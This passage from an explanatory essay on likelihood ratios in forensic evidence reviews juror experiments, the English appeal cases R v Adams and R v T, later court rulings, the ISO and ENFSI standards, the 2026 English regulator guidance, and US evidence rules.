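The juror treats the last three numbers almost alike, as Ribeiro's participants did, and gives 550,000 about one six-thousandth of its stated weight. A ceiling of this kind therefore does not prove misunderstanding. But doubt about the expert cannot explain why Ribeiro's participants also treated LRs of 5 and 55 alike, because the juror, who has that doubt, still treats a reported LR of 55 as seven times as strong as one of 5.

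Thompson and Newman asked participants to estimate the three risks, then used those estimates to calculate the LR each person should have applied. Among people who used the ladder, those given DNA evidence moved almost as far as their estimates implied. Those given the shoeprint fell about a step and a half short, so they gave it roughly a thirtieth of the weight their estimates justified. Among people who stated odds, the median effective LR was 1.5, while their estimates implied about 98.

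The estimates were not entirely sensible. When the expert reported stronger evidence, people thought a laboratory mistake and a frame-up were less likely, although the expert had said the figure covered neither. People also seemed to have prior opinions about each type of evidence. When the expert gave a random-match probability of 1 in 100 for DNA, participants on average put the chance of a coincidence at just under 1 in 1,000. For shoeprints, they thought coincidences were more likely than the expert had claimed. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, found a similar pattern among 897 mock jurors, who were more sceptical of voice comparison than of fingerprints and convicted less often on it.

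The video experiment gives the doubt explanation more support. Participants rated whether the expert was qualified, credible, trustworthy and unbiased, and whether the methods were valid. Those who gave higher ratings tended to have higher effective LRs. Morrison and colleagues think it may be reasonable to weight an LR in this way. The correlation could also arise because people who found the evidence persuasive then rated the expert more highly. People with higher prior odds also tended to have lower effective LRs, perhaps because they were reluctant to reach extreme odds.

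Doubt about an expert's claims is sometimes justified. A US judge interviewed for *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* recalled asking a firearms expert for an error rate. The expert said it was zero, because every defendant in the cases where he or she had testified had been convicted. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* found that the LRs for face comparison were smaller than the phrases on published scales suggest, and *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* raises the same concern about firearms examiners. A juror who gave little weight to "extremely strong support" from such an examiner could be closer to the truth than one who took the phrase at face value. Lund and Iyer's imagined recipient, who knew nothing about the expert's record, never more than doubled the odds.

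Doubt could therefore explain much of the shortfall when the expert reports an LR in the thousands or millions. It does not explain why weak evidence shifted people's beliefs in the wrong direction, or why they gave a shoeprint far less weight than their own estimates of error implied. Misunderstanding probably plays a large part in those results.

### What the experiments leave open

Morrison and colleagues conclude that the research does not show which way of presenting LRs people understand best. Only the video experiment set out to answer that question, and many of the other experiments had flaws that make low effective LRs hard to interpret. In seven papers, the expert's LR concerned the source of a trace, but the experimenters asked people how likely the defendant was to be guilty. A juror who accepted that the DNA on the tap was Kelly's but suspected that it got there innocently could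 appear to have misunderstood the LR. Some experimenters took the prior odds from one group of people and the posterior odds from another, so they could not work out any individual's effective LR. Eleven papers used detailed stories whose incidental facts may have affected how much people trusted the expert.

None of the experiments had people deliberate as a jury, where one juror who understands the arithmetic might correct the others or be outvoted. Most participants were not judges, lawyers or former jurors, and those who took part online may have paid less attention than they would in a courtroom.

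The review recommends testing at least two LRs on each side of the supposed threshold, with prior odds well away from even, and asking people to give odds on the source of the trace. The expert should explain LRs using the number in the case and describe how the method performed in tests under similar conditions. After the testimony, experimenters should also ask people what odds they now give and what odds they would give if they applied Bayes' rule to the expert's number. Someone who answers the second question correctly but gives much lower odds in the first has understood the LR and does not believe it.

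## What courts and standards say

In the 1990s, before psychologists had run most of these experiments, English judges had to decide whether lawyers could ask jurors to use Bayes' rule. People often cite these cases as arguments against likelihood ratios (LRs), although the first case was not about how experts should report evidence.

### R v Adams

In R v Adams, a rape case, DNA from the attacker matched Denis Adams, and a prosecution expert put the random-match probability at 1 in 200 million. The other evidence favoured Adams. According to an Open University teaching text, the victim had said her attacker was 20 to 25, but Adams was 37 and she guessed his age as 40 to 42. She did not pick him out of a line-up, and he had an alibi.

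The defence called the statistician Peter Donnelly. Donnelly (2007), in *Appealing statistics*, recalls trying to explain Bayes' theorem to the judge and jury. The defence suggested that jurors put a number on every piece of evidence, not just the DNA, and the prosecution accepted that this was a valid method. The defence offered figures only as illustrations, along these lines:

- About 200,000 men could have committed the crime, so the prior odds against Adams are 1 to 200,000.
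- The victim would fail to identify Adams with probability 0.1 if he was the attacker and 0.9 if he was not, an LR of 1/9.
- Adams would have such an alibi with probability 0.25 if he was guilty and 0.5 if he was innocent, an LR of 1/2.

Multiplying these by the LR for the DNA gives

$$\frac{1}{200{,}000} \times \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{2} \times 200{,}000{,}000 \approx 56$$

These odds correspond to a probability of about 98 percent. The defence also disputed the DNA figure. If the random-match probability were 1 in 2 million, the same calculation would give about 36 percent.

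The jury convicted Adams in January 1995, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in April 1996. The trial judge had not told jurors how to weigh the evidence if they preferred not to use Bayes' theorem. The appeal judges also objected to the theorem itself, which they said "plunges the Jury into inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity", according to *Regina v Adams*, a summary of the judgment. A second jury convicted Adams in September 1996, according to Times Higher Education's *Probable cause?*. His second appeal failed in October 1997. LCCSA's *R v Denis Adams (No.2) (1997)* summarises that ruling as keeping complex theorems out of straightforward rape cases because they confuse and distract jurors.

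The Open University notes that the 1996 remarks were obiter (not part of the binding decision) because neither side had raised the issue on appeal. The 1997 ruling concerned jurors' use of LRs for evidence such as the alibi. Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question*, point out that the ruling does not address whether experts should use LRs to form their own opinions.

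The judges' worry was reasonable, because nobody has data on how often guilty men have alibis like Adams's, and twelve jurors could easily choose twelve different numbers. But jurors still had to weigh a figure of 1 in 200 million against an alibi, and the court left them to do it by common sense. The rulings also make it harder for an expert to explain to jurors how to use an LR, because the usual explanation is Bayes' rule.

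### R v T

A 2010 ruling about a shoe mark alarmed forensic scientists much more. In July 2006 someone shot a man dead in Manchester. About 15 weeks later the police recovered a pair of size 11 Nike trainers from a suspect known in the law reports as T. The trainers had the same sole pattern as marks at the scene. They were more worn than the marks suggested and the damage differed, but the examiner thought this unsurprising after so long.

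The Forensic Science Service (FSS) examiner estimated an LR for each feature. One in five shoes that reached FSS laboratories had this pattern, so its LR was 5. He used 10 for size, 2 for wear, and a value slightly below 1 for damage because of the differences. Multiplied together, these give a little under 100. On the FSS's verbal scale, anything from 10 to 100 was "moderate" support, so he told the jury that there was "a moderate degree of scientific support" for the view that T's trainers made the marks. He never mentioned the LRs in his reports or testimony. *If shoe fits you must not calculate it* (2012), a blog post about the case, quotes his explanation that he calculated them to confirm an opinion based largely on experience.

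In cross-examination the examiner gave different figures. Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with this sole, about 3 percent of them in size 11, while people in Britain had bought about 300 million pairs of sports shoes over seven years. A juror who calculated an LR from those figures would have got a far larger one than the examiner's.

In *A Bayesian network approach to evaluating footwear evidence*, Kellett, Lagnado and colleagues (2026) compared the figures from the case with police records of shoes worn by people in custody. The table combines their pattern and size data with the examiner's likelihood ratio of 2 for wear and leaves out the damage.

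| Source of the data | LR for pattern | LR for size | Overall LR | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSS laboratories | 5 | 10 | 100 | Moderate |
| One police force's custody records, 1999–2006 | 37 | 20 | 1,500 | Strong |
| National sales | 382 | 33 | 25,000 | Very strong |

The Court of Appeal quashed T's conviction, partly because the jury might have relied on the sales figures, which exaggerated the evidence against him. It also criticised the examiner for not disclosing how he had reached his opinion. It held that footwear examiners should not use LRs because the data were too poor, and said that no expert should use them outside DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical base. The judges thought that saying the trainers "could have made" the marks was more precise than "moderate support". An examiner who went beyond "could have made" had to make clear that the opinion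 was subjective and, according to *T, Regina v*, a summary of the judgment, could not call it "scientific".

### The critics' answer

Redmayne and colleagues welcomed the demand for openness but thought "could have made" was a bad replacement. It has the same faults as "consistent with", and jurors may hear it as "probably made".

The judges complained that the FSS had data on only 8,122 shoes, when people in Britain bought about 42 million pairs a year. Redmayne and colleagues reply that pollsters predict elections from samples of about 1,000 voters. If the 8,122 shoes were a random sample and 20 percent had the pattern, the true share would almost certainly lie between 19 and 21 percent, giving an LR of 4.8 to 5.3. Whether the shoes come from the right population matters far more than how many there are. Redmayne and colleagues think shoes from criminal suspects are a better comparison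 than national sales, which cover all buyers. Kellett and colleagues agree, since sales figures also include slippers and high heels. Yet the two sets of police data give LRs of 5 and 37 for the pattern, so choosing the right kind of database does not settle the LR.

More broadly, the critics argue that an LR is a way of reasoning that an expert can use with or without a database. A doctor who testifies to never having seen such a case in forty years is also using data, drawn from memory. An examiner's report of "moderate support" means nothing unless the examiner has considered how often other shoes would agree with the mark. If courts forbid LRs, examiners may keep using them without saying so, which would defeat the court's own demand for openness. *Evidence evaluation* (2011), a response in the journal *Science & Justice*, also warned that people would read the judgment as opposing the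 logical interpretation of evidence.

This is a convincing defence of the LR as a measure of the strength of evidence, but a less convincing defence of reporting a number. The overall LR in this case could have been 100 or 1,500 depending on which police data the examiner used, and a jury that heard only one figure would not know about the other. Banning the calculation does not solve that problem, because the examiner still makes the same choice where the court cannot see it. The examiner should have shown the court the data and explained why he chose them.

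### After R v T

Strictly, the ruling in *R v T* binds courts only on footwear evidence, and the Court of Appeal soon interpreted it narrowly in *R v Dlugosz* (2013). That judgment concerned three cases in which the DNA samples were tiny and mixed, and the experts could not give a random-match probability. The appellants argued that without statistics an expert should not say how strong the evidence was. The court disagreed, and read *R v T* as allowing such opinions if they have some other reliable basis. The expert must set out the relevant experience in detail, and the jury must be told that the opinion has no statistical basis.

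The judges were reassured that two experienced scientists had described the match in similar terms. One called it "rare" to find all 20 of a person's DNA components in a mixture by chance, and the other called it "somewhat unusual". But the second scientist had published simulations in which this happened about once in 6,500 times for mixtures from three people. The simulations did not use samples as tiny as those in these cases, so the figure may be wrong here, but few people would guess that "somewhat unusual" could mean anything like 1 in 6,500. In one of the three trials, the judge had excluded a professor's statistical method for mixed DNA, so the jury heard an opinion based on experience instead.

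Footwear examiners in England and Wales still calculate LRs. Kellett and colleagues describe a 2013 burglary in which an examiner compared a mark with the 11,315 shoes that one police force had recorded over the previous year. The pattern matched 577 of them, 30 of those were the right size, and 2 of those 30 had similar wear. Narrowing the search in stages avoids assuming that pattern, size and wear are independent. It gives an LR of about 5,700, which the examiner reports in words. The figure is very uncertain because it is based on only two matching shoes. The method applied earlier to a survey of 200 shoes would give an LR of about 3,800 from these counts, with a range from roughly 1,600 to 18,000.

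Footwear examiners usually judge the damage to a shoe's sole from experience. If they think the damage is distinctive enough, some report that only the suspect's shoe could have made the mark. Kellett and colleagues call this a two-tier system, because the most confident conclusion is based on the part of the comparison with the least data.

### Numbers that crowd out other evidence

American lawyers had argued about probability in court long before Adams. In 1968 the Supreme Court of California reversed Malcolm Collins's conviction for robbery. The prosecutor had made up probabilities for features such as a yellow car and a blonde ponytail, multiplied them as if they were independent, and told jurors that only one couple in 12 million would have them all. Two years later, in the *Harvard Law Review*, Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley proposed showing jurors how a match changes a range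 of prior probabilities. If one person in 1,000 would match, for example, a juror whose prior probability was 25 percent should raise it to 99.7 percent.

The law professor Laurence Tribe replied in 1971 with "Trial by Mathematics". He thought one impressive number would crowd out evidence that is hard to quantify, such as a witness's manner or the possibility that someone planted a print. He also objected that jurors would have to put a probability on guilt before hearing the defence, and that a court that convicted at a stated probability would be announcing how many innocent people it was willing to convict.

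The experiments give little support to the fear that jurors overreact to numbers, since a reported LR of a million often had a median effect below ten. Real trials last longer than these experiments, however, and two juries convicted Adams on a DNA match despite everything that pointed the other way. His defence wanted jurors to use Bayes' rule because it gave the alibi and the failed identification a definite weight against the DNA figure of 200 million. Tribe's worry is therefore a good reason not to give jurors a large number without helping them combine it with the other evidence, but it is a weaker objection to the help itself. The objection to stating a probability of guilt does not apply to an expert who reports only an LR.

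### Comparing explanations

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, also law professors, argue that jurors and other fact-finders compare the explanations the two sides offer instead of multiplying odds. This theory is known as relative plausibility. In a civil case, the better explanation wins. In a criminal case, the jury should convict only if there is a plausible explanation in which the defendant is guilty and none in which the defendant is innocent.

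One of Allen and Pardo's arguments concerns claims with several parts. Suppose a claimant has to prove that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. The jury gives each part a probability of 0.7 and considers the two independent. Both parts pass the civil standard of more likely than not, so under the usual instructions the claimant wins. But the probability that both are true is only 0.49. Allen and Pardo conclude that the law does not treat proof as a matter of probability.

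The legal scholar Edward Cheng has suggested an answer that still uses probability, but to compare specific stories. The claimant's story, that the driver was careless and caused the injury, has a probability of 0.49. The rival stories are that the driver was careless but did not cause the injury (0.21), was careful but caused it (0.21), or was careful and did not cause it (0.09). The claimant's story is more than twice as probable as any rival.

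Even if Allen and Pardo are right about verdicts, a juror who compares explanations still needs to know how well each one accounts for the findings. If the mark is 80 times as probable on the prosecution's story as on the defence's, that helps the juror even without any odds in mind. Their theory is a stronger objection to the idea that jurors will multiply their prior odds by an expert's LR, since people who think in stories have no prior odds to multiply. It also suggests that experts should choose propositions that resemble the stories the jury will hear.

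### The presumption of innocence

Some critics say that reporting an LR conflicts with the presumption of innocence. They argue that an LR appears to answer the jury's own question, and so takes over the jury's role and weakens the prosecution's duty to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Sallavaci quotes these critics in *Algorithms on Trial* (2025), a wider study that includes 80 court cases about DNA-mixture software from four common-law countries. She argues that they misunderstand how experts form these opinions, what forensic evidence can show and what the presumption means.

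That seems right for the LR itself. The examiner supposes each proposition in turn without asserting any belief about the defendant, whereas the even prior odds that paternity experts assume are such a belief. The presumption of innocence also cannot require jurors to start with a prior probability of zero, because then no evidence could change their minds.

A more serious problem arises when a defendant says nothing and the laboratory has to choose the alternative proposition. In the burglary with the tights, the LR was a billion without the suspect's story about the pub stairs and 7 with it. A suspect who exercises the right to silence may therefore face an LR of a billion. This puts pressure on the defendant to supply a story, though it does not reverse the burden of proof.

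### From a European guideline to an international standard

Professional bodies have been much more supportive of LRs than the judges in R v T were. A 2015 guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) requires scientists evaluating findings for a court to assign an LR based on competing propositions. They must label that part of the report as an evaluation so that readers don't confuse it with advice given during an investigation.

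The interpretation part of ISO's forensic standard, published in June 2025 after about eight years of discussion, applies to every forensic discipline. Clause 6.2 requires examiners to assess the ratio between the probability of the observations under one proposition and their probability under another. If there are more than two propositions, examiners must do this for each pair. They may use a statistical model or their own judgement. Kotsoglou and Biedermann note that other clauses allow explanations, estimates and, if the examiner judges every alternative impossible, categorical opinions.

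Clause 6.2 adopts the LR as the measure of strength without requiring examiners to give a court a number, because the standard also allows them to express opinions in words. Validation is recommended but not required. ISO states that methods "should be supported by relevant validation studies", and in ISO documents "should" marks a recommendation, while "shall" marks a requirement. An untested LR can therefore meet the standard. In *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, Morrison, Elliot and colleagues (2025) advise laboratories to go further by using transparent methods that they have calibrated and validated under casework conditions.

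Following the standard is voluntary unless a regulator, court or customer requires it. *Animal Species and Identity Testing*, a review of wildlife forensics, reports that no accreditation body yet assesses laboratories against it. Some professional groups cite the standard, including the board of the Forensic Anthropology Society of Europe in *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting*.

### The English guidance of 2026

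England and Wales have a regulator with statutory powers, and its guidance is more specific than ISO's. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), also known as FSR-GUI-0004, makes a calculated LR the preferred way to express the strength of evidence when there are enough data. What the expert reports depends on how good the data are:

| Basis for the probabilities | What the expert reports |
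|---|---|
| Large, relevant, good-quality data | A number, to two significant figures if it is 10 or more |
| Limited data that another expert can inspect | An order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times", with a phrase |
| Experience alone | A phrase, with a warning that other experts may differ |

When an expert combines these sources, the form of the report depends on the least precise one. In the shoe-mark example, the 0.8 rested on judgement, so under the guidance the examiner should not report an LR of 80. The examiner would instead tell the jury that the findings are "more probable" if the defendant's shoe made the mark. The Regulator adds that it is illogical to work back from such a phrase to a number, so a juror could not use the phrase in Bayes' rule. This is close to a compromise with R v T, since the expert still reasons with an LR but gives a number only when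 the data support one.

The suggested phrases differ from ISO's, and describe how probable the findings are instead of offering "moderate support" for a proposition. For LRs between about 1 and 3, the expert says that the findings do not help. This may prevent jurors from counting weak incriminating evidence in the defendant's favour, but it also discards information. Three independent findings with LRs of 2.5 each have a combined LR of about 16, but if three experts report them separately, the jury will hear three times that the evidence does not help.

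The Regulator also requires experts to rate how widely other experts might differ, as narrow, medium or broad, and to disclose when nobody has meaningfully calibrated their judgement. This improves on ISO's text. But the guidance partly defines calibration as agreement with other experts, and examiners who agree could all be exaggerating the strength of the evidence. Proficiency tests with known answers, which the Regulator recommends, could reveal this if they record the strength of each opinion.

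When a defendant has made no comment, an expert may propose a stand-in for the defence's account. The expert must state in the report that the defendant did not supply it and offer to reconsider if the defence puts forward another. The expert may instead decline to give an opinion. These options reduce the pressure on a silent defendant, but the jury may still hear an LR based on an account the defence never gave.

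### The knife that "could have caused" the cut

The wording that the judges in R v T preferred reappeared in 2025 in guidance for the bodies that accredit laboratories. *The Assessment and Accreditation of Opinions and Interpretations using ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (EA-4/23), from the European co-operation for Accreditation, gives examples of acceptable opinions. In one, a laboratory compares a knife from a crime scene with a cut in a victim's jumper and reports that the knife "could have caused" the cut. The example leaves out how many other knives could have made the cut. In another, a laboratory finds silver paint on the jacket of a pedestrian hit by a car and reports an "indication" that the paint came from one particular car.

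Fifty-seven researchers and practitioners signed *A response to EA-4/23 INF:2025*, a letter of objection by Morrison, Biedermann and colleagues. The signatories included supporters of LRs such as Champod and Gittelson, as well as Kaye and Kotsoglou. Six of them then met EA representatives, who explained that the document was for information and set no requirements, but EA agreed to change it. EA's revised edition (2026), published on the same day as the English guidance, omits both examples and directs forensic laboratories to the ISO standard. Morrison, Biedermann and colleagues (2026) welcomed the changes in an addendum to their letter.

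### The United States

No American body has the English regulator's powers over forensic laboratories nationwide, and practice varies by discipline. According to *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, the National Research Council concluded in 2009 that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a source. DNA laboratories now commonly report LRs for mixtures. For fingerprints, the Justice Department's standard wording, which it began publishing in 2018, lets its examiners report a categorical "source identification" but not make the claim that would justify it, that they have excluded every other source in the world.

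Federal courts do not require LRs either. Since December 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has stated explicitly that whoever calls an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets the rule's tests of reliability. A judge could therefore exclude either an LR or an identification if it came from an untested method. In August 2025 the federal judiciary invited comments on a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same tests to a machine's output when a party offers it without an expert. For DNA software, that would matter only if a lawyer tried to present the program's LR without an expert witness to explain it.
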